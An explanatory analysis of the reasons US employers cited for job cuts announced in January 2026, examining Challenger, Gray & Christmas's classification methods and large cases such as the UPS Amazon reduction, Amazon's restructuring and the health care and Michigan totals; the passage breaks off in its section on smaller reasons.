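# Reasons employers gave for US job cuts announced in January 2026

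## What the Challenger report counts and how it assigns reasons

The Challenger report is a monthly count of job cuts announced by US-based employers. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm in Chicago, compiles it and sorts the cuts by industry, state and the reason the employer gave. The firm's *Challenger Report* (2026), published on 5 February, counted 108,435 cuts announced in January 2026, more than in any January since 2009. The loss of a contract was the leading reason, with 28% of the cuts, and artificial intelligence came fifth, with 7%. How much these shares reveal about why employers cut jobs depends first on what the firm counts and how it picks a reason.

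Employers pay outplacement firms such as Challenger, Gray & Christmas to provide coaching and job-search support to the workers they lay off. The report also serves as advertising for this business, and an invitation to buy the firm's outplacement services appears below the web version of the January figures. As a business, the firm has no duty to document its methods as a statistical office would, and it gives little detail about them, though its commercial interest is not evidence that the count is skewed.

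People use the figures anyway, partly because they come early. The January count appeared five weeks before the government's layoff figures for the same month. In November 2025, when the government's monthly jobs report was not coming out on schedule, journalists turned to private sources such as this one. Marketplace's *October layoffs hit 20-year high, warning sign or routine reset?* (2025) is an example.

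The firm publishes annual totals back to 1989, but the oldest look less reliable than the rest. A statistician who phoned the firm reported in Statistical Ideas' *Difficulties w job cut data* (2014) that the 1989 figures came from a predecessor organisation. The 1992 total is exactly 500,000, and that year's third and fourth quarters differ by one job, so the total looks more like an estimate than a count. The categories have also changed over time, and AI was added only in 2023.

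The firm's research department uses public statements and government filings to track announcements, according to the trade publication CFO Dive. The exchange operator CME Group describes the source more narrowly in *US*, its guide to the indicator, as mass-layoff data from state labour departments. CFO Dive's description fits the firm's own examples better, since one of them involves a news article and a union's press release.

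The government filings presumably include WARN notices, which US law requires many employers to file before a large layoff or closure, normally 60 days ahead. Most states publish these notices daily or weekly, with company names and addresses, as the Cleveland Fed explained in *Layoffs during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). The firm can use the name and address to place a cut in a state and an industry, but to assign a reason it has to look at what the employer has said.

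Two cases in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) show how the firm assigns reasons. Visa explained a 7% cut as part of a drive for efficiency, with AI changing how work gets done, and Challenger filed those cuts under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing positions after adopting software from Datavant. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, hospital leaders called that misleading, and the hospital did not make clear which product it was using. Challenger filed the 12 cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", a category it uses when an employer states that new technology was the main reason and alludes to AI without tying the cuts to it directly.

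The firm looks for a main reason, using the employer's explanation if it is clear and its own judgement otherwise. Even clear explanations require some judgement. Visa, for example, cited efficiency as well as AI, so another reader might have classified its statement as cost-cutting.

The monthly reports do not list the announcements behind the totals, so nobody outside the firm can recount them. They also do not define the reasons, although several overlap. An employer that is losing customers could plausibly be counted under market and economic conditions, demand downturn, financial loss or cost-cutting. The firm does not say how it classifies cuts when an employer gives two reasons equal weight, or how it treats jobs that US-based employers cut abroad.

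The Challenger report also gives no minimum size for a cut and no estimate of how many it misses. CME Group cautions that the count leaves out jobs that employers cut in small batches over a long period. But the count did include the 12 nurses at Montefiore, whose union had publicised their case, so publicity seems to matter more than size in whether the firm counts a cut.

### Announced cuts and actual layoffs

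The firm counts job cuts when an employer publicly announces a plan to reduce its workforce. The layoffs happen later, when the jobs end, which can be long after the announcement. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that employers had set most of January's plans at the end of 2025. If a plan runs over several years, the firm records the announced figure straight away. If an employer announces a range, the firm also records the announced figure, but it does not explain which end of the range it uses.

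In a recent example, Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, the sector's highest total since at least 2012. That month's total seems to include the whole plan, which has about four years to run.

Some announced cuts never become layoffs. The firm says its totals include workers who will take early retirement or other special offers to leave. CME Group says the count also does not separate layoffs from attrition (not replacing people who leave).

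Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report September 2025* (2025) lists 5,656 rescinded layoffs and rehiring attempts at eight government agencies as hiring plans, so a cut that an employer later withdraws apparently stays in the total.

State totals can include jobs cut elsewhere, because the firm assigns a cut to the employer's headquarters unless the announcement names the location of the layoffs. Through September 2025, it attributed 298,901 cuts to Washington, D.C., because it counted reductions at federal agencies there, wherever the staff worked. In January 2026, Georgia led all states with 31,415 cuts, up from 267 a year earlier. Nearly all of them must come from one plan by the parcel company UPS, which is based in Atlanta but has employees across the country.

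The official figures come instead from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys a random sample of about 21,000 workplaces and estimates how many people left their jobs during the month, and how they left. "Layoffs and discharges" are departures the employer initiated, including dismissals for cause and the end of seasonal jobs. Retirements are counted separately. For January 2026, the Bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) gives a preliminary figure of 1.6 million layoffs and discharges, or 1.0% of employment.

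January's announced cuts were about a fifteenth of that number. The ratio is only a rough guide to scale, because much of the official figure is ordinary turnover that no employer would announce, and some announced cuts are not layoffs. Still, the reasons in the Challenger report cover only a small and unusually visible part of all job loss. The ratio was similar the year before, with 1.2 million announced cuts and 21.2 million layoffs and discharges.

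The two counts also did not move together. Announced cuts tripled from 35,553 in December to 108,435 in January. Part of the increase is seasonal. Andy Challenger said the first quarter usually brings many cuts, and the firm does not seasonally adjust its figures. The official figure, which is seasonally adjusted, fell by 35,000, a change too small to distinguish from sampling noise, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes* (2026). Layoffs in transportation, warehousing and utilities fell by a statistically significant 55,000 in the same month that UPS announced 30,000 cuts.

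These are consistent, because UPS had announced a plan and the survey counts departures. The survey also couldn't reliably detect January's announced cuts, even if all 108,435 people had left that month. The Bureau treats a monthly change in total layoffs as significant only if it reaches 237,000, which is more than twice that number.

Announcements may still be an early sign of layoffs. *Layoff Announcements* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, seasonally adjusted the firm's quarterly totals and used a Granger causality test to check whether past announcements improve forecasts of JOLTS layoffs beyond what past layoffs alone can predict. With the pandemic period excluded, they did, and the result was significant at the 1% level.

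Statistical Ideas reached the opposite view in 2014. It compared the firm's totals with the course of the economy, found no useful early warning in them, and preferred weekly unemployment benefit claims. A formal test on a longer series probably deserves more weight than a reading of charts, but that test covered only the totals, not whether the firm assigns the reasons correctly.

### The reasons cited in January 2026

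The firm sorted January's cuts under 14 reasons. The shares below are percentages of the 108,435 total.

| Cited reason | Job cuts | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contract loss | 30,784 | 28.4% |
| Market/economic conditions | 28,392 | 26.2% |
| Restructuring | 20,044 | 18.5% |
| Closing | 12,738 | 11.7% |
| Artificial intelligence | 7,624 | 7.0% |
| Cost-cutting | 3,832 | 3.5% |
| Demand downturn | 2,172 | 2.0% |
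| EV tax credit expiration | 1,100 | 1.0% |
| DOGE downstream impact | 826 | 0.8% |
| Acquisition/merger | 499 | 0.5% |
| Tariffs | 294 | 0.3% |
| Relocation (domestic) | 55 | under 0.1% |
| Financial loss | 54 | under 0.1% |
| Consolidation | 21 | under 0.1% |
| **Total** | **108,435** | **100%** |

Contract loss means that a customer ended or reduced its business with the employer. Market and economic conditions broadly covers the state of the economy or of the employer's own market. Restructuring covers reorganisation, such as removing layers of management, and closing means shutting a store, plant, unit or department. Among the smaller labels, "EV" stands for electric vehicles, whose buyers lost a federal tax credit in 2025. "DOGE downstream impact" refers to private and non-profit organisations that lost federal money after cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency.

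Another 14 categories had no cuts in January, among them bankruptcy and voluntary severance. The list changes with events and has at various times included COVID-19, labour disputes and avian flu. "No Reason Provided" was also at zero, so the firm attached a reason to every cut that month. In 2025, 21,918 cuts had no reason attached.

The 14 figures add up to exactly 108,435, which is also the total by industry and by state. The sum would be higher if the firm counted a cut under every reason an employer mentioned, so each cut is listed under only one reason. The firm may still sometimes divide a single announcement between two reasons, but it did not do so in the Visa and Montefiore cases.

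This rule hides mixed motives. Andy Challenger said hospitals in January were struggling with inflation, high labour costs and lower payments from Medicaid and Medicare, the public health insurance programmes. If a hospital shuts a department under all of these pressures, the firm could list the cuts under closing, market and economic conditions, or cost-cutting, and the table would show only the reason it chose. Similarly, the 7% for AI is the share of cuts for which the firm took AI to be the main stated reason. AI may have played a smaller part in many other cuts. Employers may also have overstated its part in the cuts counted under AI, which is a separate issue from how the firm assigns reasons.

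Readers usually can't match reasons to employers, because the report has one table by industry and another by reason but none that combines the two. For example, health care companies and health products manufacturers announced 17,107 cuts in January, the most since April 2020, but the report doesn't show how many of those were due to closings. The accompanying text names the company and the cause for a few very large announcements. Readers can sometimes infer the reason from the totals. If the 30,000 cuts at UPS were all counted under one reason, it must be contract loss, because no other category has that many cuts.

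The firm writes that AI "has been cited in 79,449 job cut announcements" since 2023, but that figure is the number of jobs, not announcements. An employer that cuts 10,000 jobs therefore counts as much as a thousand employers that cut ten each, and very few employers may account for a reason's large share.

One or two companies can therefore determine the ranking of reasons in a single month. Without UPS, contract loss would have accounted for 784 cuts in January and ranked ninth instead of first. Amazon announced another 16,000 cuts, and the two companies together accounted for 42% of the month's total.

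October 2025 had been similar. Marketplace listed 48,000 cuts at UPS and 14,000 at Amazon, in a month when cuts totaled 153,074. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) lists cost-cutting as the leading reason, with 50,437 cuts, only slightly more than the UPS figure alone. CME Group (2025) reported that restructuring led in November with 20,217 cuts, and it also reported that closings led in December with 12,949. Contract loss in January was the fourth different leading reason in four months. AI then led for five months in a row, from March to July 2026, which is harder to attribute to one employer.

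## Contract loss and the UPS announcement

Contract loss was the leading reason for job cuts announced in January. Suppose a cleaning firm employs 40 people in one client's offices. The client switches to a rival, and the firm lays off the 40 cleaners because it has no other work for them. The rival may well hire about 40 people to clean the same offices, but a count of job cuts includes only the first firm's layoffs.

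The firm could also cut 40 jobs for reasons in other categories. If offices across the city emptied and many clients ordered less cleaning, the cause would be a fall in demand, and rivals would be cutting jobs too. If the firm removed a layer of supervisors but kept every client, the cause would be restructuring. If it shut a branch, the cause would be a closing.

The categories overlap because an employer may restructure or close sites in response to contract loss or falling demand. If a cleaning firm shuts a branch after losing its main client, the job cuts fit under both contract loss and closing, but Challenger can list them under only one.

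Contract loss is normally a small category, with 16,797 cuts in all of 2025, but it reached 30,784 in January 2026. The 30,000 UPS cuts probably make up all but 784 of these. No other category was large enough to include them, and *Job Cuts Surge in January; Highest January Total Since 2009* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026) attributes them to the loss of a customer. Challenger may have split the UPS cuts between several reasons, but this is unlikely, because other employers would then have to account for thousands of contract-loss cuts in a single month. The firm usually names the employers behind very large numbers, and it names no others for contract loss.

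### What UPS announced

When UPS presented its fourth-quarter results on 27 January 2026, chief executive Carol Tomé told analysts that the company was in the last six months of its Amazon "glide down", its term for gradually reducing the parcels it delivers for the retailer. It would drop another million Amazon parcels a day during 2026. UPS would also eliminate up to 30,000 jobs, according to CP24's *UPS to eliminate 30,000 more jobs as Amazon volume cuts accelerate* (2026). FreightWaves' *UPS sees higher profits in 2026 from network, Amazon downsizing* (2026) reported that chief financial officer Brian Dykes expected to save about 25 million operating hours and to close two dozen buildings in the first half of the year, with more closures possible later.

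"Up to 30,000" is a ceiling, and Challenger recorded 30,000. In this case, at least, the firm counted the top of the range.

Many of the jobs were part-time. Dividing 25 million hours by 30,000 positions gives about 830 hours each, compared with roughly 2,080 in a full-time year. Part of the gap may be because a job cut in June saves only half a year of hours. About 12,000 full-time employees would work 25 million hours in a year. Challenger counts a part-time sorting job the same as a full-time driving job.

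Dykes also said that UPS planned no layoffs. It would shrink through attrition, often by not replacing part-time workers who left, and through a second round of buyouts for full-time drivers. Supply Chain Dive reported that UPS later accepted about 7,500 drivers for the buyouts. If UPS cut the full 30,000 positions, about three-quarters of the cuts would come from attrition.

The official survey does not count a layoff when a package handler resigns and UPS leaves the job empty. The leading reason for announced job cuts in January may therefore have produced very few layoffs. The cuts would mostly hurt people who might otherwise have applied for those jobs. Challenger has a category for voluntary severance and buyouts but listed no January cuts there, so the firm evidently classified the UPS plan by its cause rather than by how people would leave.

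UPS seems to have expected to cut the maximum number of jobs it had announced for 2026. In its January earnings release, UPS (2026) reported a reduction of about 48,000 operational positions in 2025, including 15,000 fewer seasonal ones. According to Supply Chain Dive, Dykes said in July that the two-year total would be nearly 78,000, which leaves about 30,000 for 2026. By then the company had about 460,000 employees, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), down from about 490,000 at the end of 2024.

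### Whether UPS lost a contract

UPS had asked to reduce its business with Amazon but kept it as a customer. Challenger incorrectly wrote that UPS announced the cuts "after severing ties with Amazon".

The reduction dates from January 2025, when the companies' contract was up for renewal, as Fortune (2025) reported. Amazon was UPS's largest customer, accounting for 20% to 25% of its US parcel volume and 11.8% of its total revenue. Tomé told analysts that UPS had used the renewal to reassess the relationship and had considered several options. She expected diminishing returns from the business if UPS did nothing, according to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2025). UPS instead reached an agreement in principle with Amazon to cut the volume by more than half by the second half of 2026.

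Tomé's reason for reducing Amazon deliveries was profit. According to KSL's *UPS reducing Amazon delivery volume; shares slump on 2025 revenue hit* (2025), she called the Amazon business "extraordinarily dilutive", meaning that it lowered the company's average margin, and described the decision as "UPS taking control of our destiny". Tomé said parcels from Amazon's own fulfilment centres were unprofitable, and UPS planned to stop carrying them. It would keep profitable work such as customer returns and parcels that independent sellers send out themselves, Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported. FreightWaves put the unprofitable part at about 60% of UPS's Amazon business.

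UPS and Amazon both said that UPS had decided to carry fewer Amazon parcels. An Amazon spokesperson told Supply Chain Dive that Amazon had offered UPS more parcels and that UPS had requested the reduction. Amazon's account matters because a company that loses a large customer has an obvious motive to present the loss as its own decision. UPS was still under some pressure, since Amazon had built its own delivery network and Jonathan Chappell, an analyst at Evercore ISI, considered UPS's dependence on Amazon a long-term risk. UPS may have been leaving a business that it expected to get worse anyway.

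UPS and Amazon kept working together. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon still provided 8.8% of UPS's revenue, and Tomé expected the work on returns to grow. In October, three months after UPS completed the reduction, BNN Bloomberg's *UPS raises annual forecasts as higher-margin parcels drive quarterly profit beat* (2026) still described Amazon as UPS's largest customer. Amazon's share of revenue had fallen by about a quarter since 2024, while its parcel volume had fallen by more than half. This is consistent with UPS having dropped the parcels that earned it the least.

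Unlike UPS, the cleaning firm in the example would have been glad to have its client back. On the day UPS announced the 30,000 cuts, it forecast that revenue would rise from $88.7 billion to about $89.7 billion, and by October it expected $92.6 billion.

The UPS plan still belongs under contract loss if the category includes every reduction in business with a customer, whoever decided on it. But readers who take "loss" in its ordinary sense will think the employers' customers left them, which is not what happened at UPS, which accounts for 97% of the category.

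### Other reasons Challenger could have chosen

The best evidence for contract loss is that UPS linked the jobs to Amazon's parcels. In its release, the company wrote that it had begun to reconfigure its network in connection with "planned volume declines from our largest customer", and it used the change in that customer's volume to calculate the savings. Dykes later described the 78,000 positions as "associated with that volume".

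The numbers are roughly consistent with this account. UPS removed a total of two million Amazon parcels a day, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *UPS Completes Amazon Pullback, Turns Focus to Higher-Value B2B Freight* (2026), and Tomé's plan for 2026 covered one million of them. Excluding seasonal jobs, UPS cut about 33,000 operational positions in 2025 and planned to cut up to 30,000 in 2026. It therefore cut or planned to cut a similar number of jobs for each million daily parcels removed, as one would expect if volume determined the size of the cuts. The comparison is only suggestive, because UPS was also automating its buildings in both years.

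There is also a good case for attributing the job cuts to restructuring. UPS listed them in its release as part of a "transformation strategy" that had run for several years. The programme behind the cuts extended an earlier one, Network of the Future, under which UPS permanently closed 11 buildings in 2024, before it announced the Amazon agreement. Tomé later called the whole effort "a deliberate structural reset".

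UPS carried out a more typical restructuring in a separate programme called Fit to Serve, which ended in 2025 and cut about 14,000 positions, most of them in management. The cuts announced in January 2026 were to the operational workforce, which includes drivers and package handlers.

Building closures were part of UPS's plan. The company ended daily operations at 93 buildings in 2025, scheduled 24 more closures for the first half of 2026 and expected to reach nearly 150 over the two years. It was closing buildings because it had fewer parcels to sort and could handle the rest elsewhere, so the closures were a way of carrying out the job cuts more than a separate reason for them. UPS also offered buyouts to drivers, so the cuts went beyond the staff who worked inside the buildings.

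Automation is harder to rule out as a cause. Dykes said that UPS was closing labour-intensive conventional sites and moving their work to automated ones. Distribution Strategy Group reported that automated buildings handled 68.5% of US parcels by mid-2026, up from 64% a year earlier, and that Tomé put their cost per parcel about 28% below that of conventional buildings. When UPS announced the first round of cuts in 2025, Fortune described the company as retooling its network to use less human labour. Given savings of that size, UPS would probably have eliminated some of these jobs even if it had kept all of Amazon's parcels.

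It is unclear how many of the job cuts came from lower volume and how many from automation, because each change made the other easier. UPS executives said in January 2025 that the smaller volume would let them close inefficient buildings sooner and speed up automation. A building is easier to empty when fewer parcels pass through it, and unprofitable parcels are easier to give up when the remaining ones are cheaper to sort. Challenger listed no January cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", which would have been the nearest category if it had taken automation as the main reason.

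The UPS cuts could also reasonably have been attributed to cost-cutting. Transport Topics' *UPS Plans on Revenue of $89.7B in 2026, Above Expectations* (2026) presented the same 30,000 job cuts as part of a cost-savings push. It cited the high cost of UPS's hourly workforce, partly due to the company's labour contract with 330,000 members of the Teamsters union. UPS expected to save about $3 billion in 2026.

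These explanations mostly describe steps in one sequence. UPS judged that many Amazon parcels cost more to deliver than they earned, so it gave them up. It then needed fewer buildings and workers, and it concentrated the remaining work in automated sites. The label "contract loss" covers the lost parcels but not UPS's reason for giving them up or how it reorganized the work. It is probably still the best single label, because UPS tied the number of jobs to Amazon's volume. The firm that classified the cuts could have chosen another label, though. It cannot have counted most of UPS's October 2025 cuts as contract loss, because they exceeded the total for that category for all of 2025.

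Whichever category Challenger chose for the UPS plan would have been the leading reason for job cuts in January. Counting the plan under restructuring would have raised that category to 50,044 cuts (46% of the month's total), while counting it under cost-cutting would have raised that one to 33,832 (31%). In either case, contract loss would have accounted for 0.7%.

### The January shares without UPS

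Without the UPS plan, January's total falls from 108,435 to 78,435. The table assumes that Challenger counted all 30,000 cuts under contract loss.

| Cited reason | Job cuts without UPS | Share with UPS | Share without UPS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Market/economic conditions | 28,392 | 26.2% | 36.2% |
| Restructuring | 20,044 | 18.5% | 25.6% |
| Closing | 12,738 | 11.7% | 16.2% |
| Artificial intelligence | 7,624 | 7.0% | 9.7% |
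| Cost-cutting | 3,832 | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| Demand downturn | 2,172 | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| EV tax credit expiration | 1,100 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| DOGE downstream impact | 826 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Contract loss | 784 | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| Acquisition/merger | 499 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Tariffs | 294 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Three smallest reasons | 130 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **78,435** | **100%** | **100%** |

Market and economic conditions ranks first, with more than a third of the cuts. Because the total is smaller, the share of each reason other than contract loss grows by the same factor, about 1.38, so their order does not change.

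AI's share rises from 7.0% to 9.7% only because leaving out UPS shrinks the total. Employers cited AI for 7,624 cuts either way, and restructuring remains about 2.6 times as large. The UPS plan therefore doesn't affect how AI compares with the other reasons, but it changes AI's share of all cuts by almost three percentage points.

The figures without UPS show that the high rank of contract loss does not mean many employers were losing customers in January. They are not a correction to the full figures, because UPS did announce the plan. There is also no clear point at which to stop excluding large employers, since Amazon's cuts alone make up a fifth of the remaining total.

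Cuts were not widespread in UPS's industry either. Other transportation employers announced 1,243 cuts in January 2026, fewer than the 1,412 the whole industry announced a year earlier. Across all industries, UPS accounts for about half of the increase from January 2025. Without UPS, the total would have been 58% higher than a year earlier instead of 118%, although this comparison is somewhat unfair because it removes the employer with the most cuts from only one of the two months.

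## Economic conditions, restructuring and closings

After contract loss, the reasons employers gave for the most cuts were market and economic conditions (28,392), restructuring (20,044) and closings (12,738). Together these account for 78% of January's cuts outside UPS. They are different kinds of explanation, since economic conditions are a pressure from outside the employer, restructuring is a decision by its managers, and a closing is the shutdown of a site or department.

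A single job cut can fit under closing, restructuring and economic conditions, but Challenger would have to pick one. In January, for example, the hospital operator MercyOne gave notice that it would close a clinic in Ottumwa, Iowa, cutting 40 jobs. The Gazette's *MercyOne hospital in Mason City laying off 34 employees* (2026) described the closure as part of a larger reorganisation at MercyOne's parent, Trinity Health, which was moving some of its billing work to an outside company. Trinity said payments for care did not cover its costs.

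### Market and economic conditions

Because the firm does not define this category, readers have interpreted it differently. CBS News' *Layoffs jumped in January as companies pull back on hiring* described it as "stock market and economic conditions", although "market" more likely means the market the employer sells in. Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) explained it as employers waiting out uncertainty over tariffs and inflation.

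Employers can cite economic conditions for job cuts even when the economy is growing, because their own costs can rise faster than their income. The unemployment rate was 4.4%, and the Federal Reserve said in late January that the economy was growing at a solid pace, as CBS News also reported.

Health care employers announced 17,107 job cuts in January 2026, up from 2,876 a year earlier. Andy Challenger named rising costs and lower payments from Medicaid and Medicare as pressures on hospitals. The two programmes largely set their own rates, so when wages and drug prices rise, a hospital cannot simply charge the programmes more. It has to find the money elsewhere or spend less.

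Trinity, for example, was close to breaking even in the year to June 2025, losing $12.2 million on operating revenue of $25.4 billion. It expected changes in government funding to lower its annual revenue by as much as $1.5 billion, or about 6%. Healthcare Dive (2026) attributed the expected drop to a 2025 law that cut more than $1 trillion from federal health spending, and to the expiry of extra subsidies for private insurance. People who lose their insurance still come to hospitals, which often have to treat them without being paid.

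Health care still added nearly 82,000 jobs in January, more than 60% of all new jobs in the country, according to Fortune (2026). Trinity complained of a shortage of clinical staff while it was cutting billing jobs. Hospitals had enough patients but too little money, so their cuts are poor evidence of a general fall in demand.

The Challenger report does not show which reason the firm chose for the health care cuts. Andy Challenger's description points to economic conditions, but hospitals gave several reasons. *7 hospital, health system layoffs in January*, from Becker's ASC Review, reports that Pomona Valley Hospital in California blamed state and federal funding cuts for the loss of 265 positions. Hennepin Healthcare in Minneapolis was eliminating about 100 positions to stabilise its finances, which sounds more like cost-cutting. Teton Valley Health Care in Idaho laid off 26 people and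 planned to close its infusion clinic. Challenger has categories for federal cuts and for outsourcing work to a US company, but it listed no January cuts under either, so it must have counted any such cuts under another reason.

Pomona Valley's 265 is the largest number on the Becker's list. The five hospitals that gave numbers account for a little over 500 cuts in total, so most of the 17,107 cuts must come from elsewhere.

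### The employers behind Michigan's total

The state figures point to Michigan, where Challenger counted 19,714 cuts in January, up from 2,923 a year earlier and more than in any other state except Georgia. The only Michigan employer it named was Dow, a chemicals maker based in Midland. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Dow planned to cut about 4,500 jobs from its global workforce of 34,600. Even if Challenger assigned all of those cuts to Michigan, about 15,200 of the state's cuts would remain unexplained.

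Layoff notices cover few of the job cuts announced in Michigan in January 2026. WARN Firehose's *Michigan Layoffs* (2026), a compilation of state filings, lists seven notices for the month, covering about 1,577 workers. General Motors' electric-vehicle plant Factory ZERO accounts for 1,140 of those workers. That leaves roughly 14,000 announced cuts with no obvious employer.

If one employer announced all of these cuts, it was almost certainly in health care, because no other industry had that many cuts once those at UPS and Amazon are excluded. The most likely one is Trinity Health, based in Livonia, Michigan. In January it said it would eliminate 10.5% of the positions in its revenue cycle department, which bills patients and insurers. It would not say how many people that was, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trinity Health cuts revenue cycle workforce by 10.5%*.

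Trinity employs 133,000 people in all, and 10.5% of 133,000 is 13,965. Challenger may have applied the percentage to the whole workforce by mistake.

The health care and Michigan totals both fit this explanation. Subtracting 13,965 from the health care total leaves 3,142 cuts, close to the 2,876 of January 2025. Subtracting both 13,965 and Dow's 4,500 from Michigan's total leaves 1,249, slightly more than the cuts at the GM plant alone. Both remainders look ordinary for a single month. In February, health care had 2,121 cuts and Michigan had 431, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Layoffs Plunge 55% to 48,307 in February; Hiring Plans Down 56% YTD* (2026).

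The true number of affected workers at Trinity must be far lower than 13,965, because a billing department that large would have to include every nurse and doctor in the company. The Gazette reported that just over 140 workers in Iowa were affected. *Trinity Health to lay off 557 IT workers* (Hughes, 2026) described the September layoffs of 557 technology workers as Trinity's second wave of the year.

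An error is the simplest explanation for these two puzzling numbers, but that is an inference from arithmetic. Several Michigan employers could have announced large cuts without attracting much notice, and the match with 13,965 could be a coincidence. Challenger has kept the January figures. Its February report carried both totals forward unchanged, and in December Blumenfeld still treated January as the health care sector's highest month of 2026.

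If the Trinity figure was an error, health care job cuts may not have been unusually high in January. Without it, the sector's total is 3,142, below its average of about 4,400 a month in the first 11 months of 2025, although Trinity's actual cuts would have to be added back. Hospitals would still be under pressure, but there would be little evidence that this pressure caused a surge of job cuts in January.

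A Democratic Party spokesperson blamed President Trump for "over 19,000 layoffs in January in Michigan alone", in a statement reproduced in the Democratic National Committee's *ICYMI* (2026). Michigan Public's *Michigan lost more jobs in January than every state but one* (2026) also treated the cuts as jobs already lost in the state. Even if the count is right, it measures planned cuts, and many of the jobs at Dow and Trinity are in other states or countries.

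### Restructuring and the Amazon cut

Restructuring is a change managers make to the organisation. They may have made it because sales were falling, new software had changed the work, or they thought the company had too many managers. Amazon gave having too many managers as its reason for the largest reorganisation announced in January.

On 28 January, Beth Galetti, Amazon's senior vice president in charge of personnel, told employees that the company was eliminating about 16,000 roles. In the message, which Amazon (2026) published, she said the aim was to reduce layers, increase "ownership" (employees' responsibility for their own work) and remove bureaucracy. She presented the cuts as the completion of a reorganisation announced in October, when Amazon had cut 14,000 jobs. Many teams had finished their changes then, but others needed until January.

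Amazon gave most US employees 90 days to look for another job inside the company, so some of the 16,000 may have changed jobs without leaving, though Challenger counted the full number. Amazon also offered severance pay and other support. Galetti wrote that regular rounds of broad cuts were "not our plan", but she did not rule out more, saying that every team would keep making adjustments.

Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy had been calling for a flatter organisation since 2024, HR Dive (2026) reported. In June 2025 he also told employees that efficiency gains from AI would probably "reduce our total corporate workforce" over the next few years, according to Fortune (2025). Many readers connected the later cuts with that message.

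Andy Challenger acknowledged what Jassy had said about AI but judged that Amazon's January cut was "due more to over hiring and reducing layers than to the new technology". Jassy had given a similar explanation for the October round, telling analysts that it was "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", and that rapid growth had left Amazon with too many people and too many layers.

Some evidence supports the over-hiring explanation. Amazon recruited heavily when demand rose during the pandemic, according to *Amazon cuts more corporate jobs in post-pandemic downsize* (Hallam, 2026). Its workforce grew from about 650,000 at the start of 2019 to around 1.6 million, by Axios's figures. However, most of those employees work in warehouses and delivery, while the cuts were to corporate jobs, so the total is weak evidence of how many office staff Amazon had hired or needed.

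The two explanations are also compatible, since a company that expects AI to take over some office work may be quicker to remove a layer of managers and slower to rebuild it. Neither Jassy's statements nor Galetti's message shows how much that expectation mattered. They do show that Amazon's stated reason in January was its management structure, and Challenger records the reason employers state.

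Challenger does not say which reason it assigned to Amazon's cuts, but restructuring is likely. Its report says that Amazon announced them "as it restructures its layers of management". If Challenger counted all 16,000 under one reason, only restructuring and economic conditions had large enough totals. The totals for closing and AI were too small to include them, and UPS accounted for nearly all of the contract loss total. Economic conditions would be an odd choice, because ABC News' *Amazon to reduce workforce by 16,000, company says in email to staff* (2026) described Amazon's business as booming.

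On this reading, Amazon accounts for 80% of restructuring cuts, and all other employers together for 4,044. The suspected Trinity figure of 13,965 cuts is too large to fit under closing, or under restructuring alongside Amazon's cuts, so it would have to fall under economic conditions. It would make up almost half of that category, which would otherwise have 14,427 cuts and rank below restructuring. A different employer would then dominate each of the three leading reasons, and the ranking would mostly reflect the size of three announcements.

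The Amazon cut also shows that Challenger counts at least some jobs outside the United States. The firm recorded all 16,000, which Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) described as corporate jobs worldwide. Challenger attributed 19,526 January cuts to Washington, Amazon's home state, most of them presumably Amazon's. The Olympian newspaper reported that only 2,198 of Amazon's layoffs were in Washington.

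### Closings

Closing is the easiest of the three reasons to verify, because a shutdown can be observed and the employer often has to file a notice. But the identifiable January closings account for only a small part of the 12,738 cuts attributed to closings.

The best-known closings were at Amazon, which decided in January to shut all its Amazon Fresh and Amazon Go shops. The Olympian reported that this led to 401 layoffs in Washington state, separate from the corporate cuts there. The national number was higher because Amazon also had shops in other states. The closing of MercyOne's clinic in Ottumwa cut another 40 jobs. In Michigan, three of the seven WARN notices in January were for closures. UPS planned to close two dozen buildings, but Challenger seems to have counted its job cuts under contract loss.

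At least 9,545 of the cuts attributed to closings, or about three-quarters, came from employers that Challenger places outside retail, since retailers announced 3,193 cuts in January for all reasons combined. The closings could include factories, warehouses, clinics and offices.

An employer that cites a closing identifies which jobs will end, but doesn't explain why it chose that site or why it closed anything. A shop may close because customers stopped coming, because the rent went up, or because the owner no longer wants to run shops. A factory may close because its product no longer sells, or because the company can make the same product more cheaply elsewhere, in which case demand may be healthy. Axios described closings as "typical business churn", which is fair for many of them, but the category would also include closures in a recession.

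Challenger has separate categories for bankruptcy, relocation and consolidation, all of which can involve closing a site. In January it listed no cuts under bankruptcy, 55 under domestic relocation and 21 under consolidation. Challenger could have used one of these categories if an employer gave it as the main reason for a closure, so the closing category probably contains many cases in which the employer announced the shutdown without giving a clear cause. It may also contain cases in which Challenger considered the shutdown itself the best description.

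Closing is hard to compare with economic conditions as a reason for job cuts. In February, closing was the leading reason, with 10,736 cuts against 10,114 for economic conditions. A difference that small could easily come from how a few employers worded their announcements.

### The smaller reasons

Six smaller reasons account for another 8,723 cuts, or 8% of the total. Most of them would otherwise fall under one of the broad categories.

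Cost-cutting (3,832) is the least specific reason. Almost every employer that cuts jobs wants to lower its costs, and the term does not show whether the employer was losing money or trying to raise profits. Demand downturn (2,172) is narrower than economic conditions because it covers customers buying less but not rising wages or expensive credit.

Employers attributed 1,100 job cuts to the end of the electric-vehicle tax credit, which made electric cars more expensive for buyers and meant manufacturers needed fewer workers to build them. The total is close to the 1,140 workers in the notice for GM's Factory ZERO, so GM may account for most or all of these cuts.

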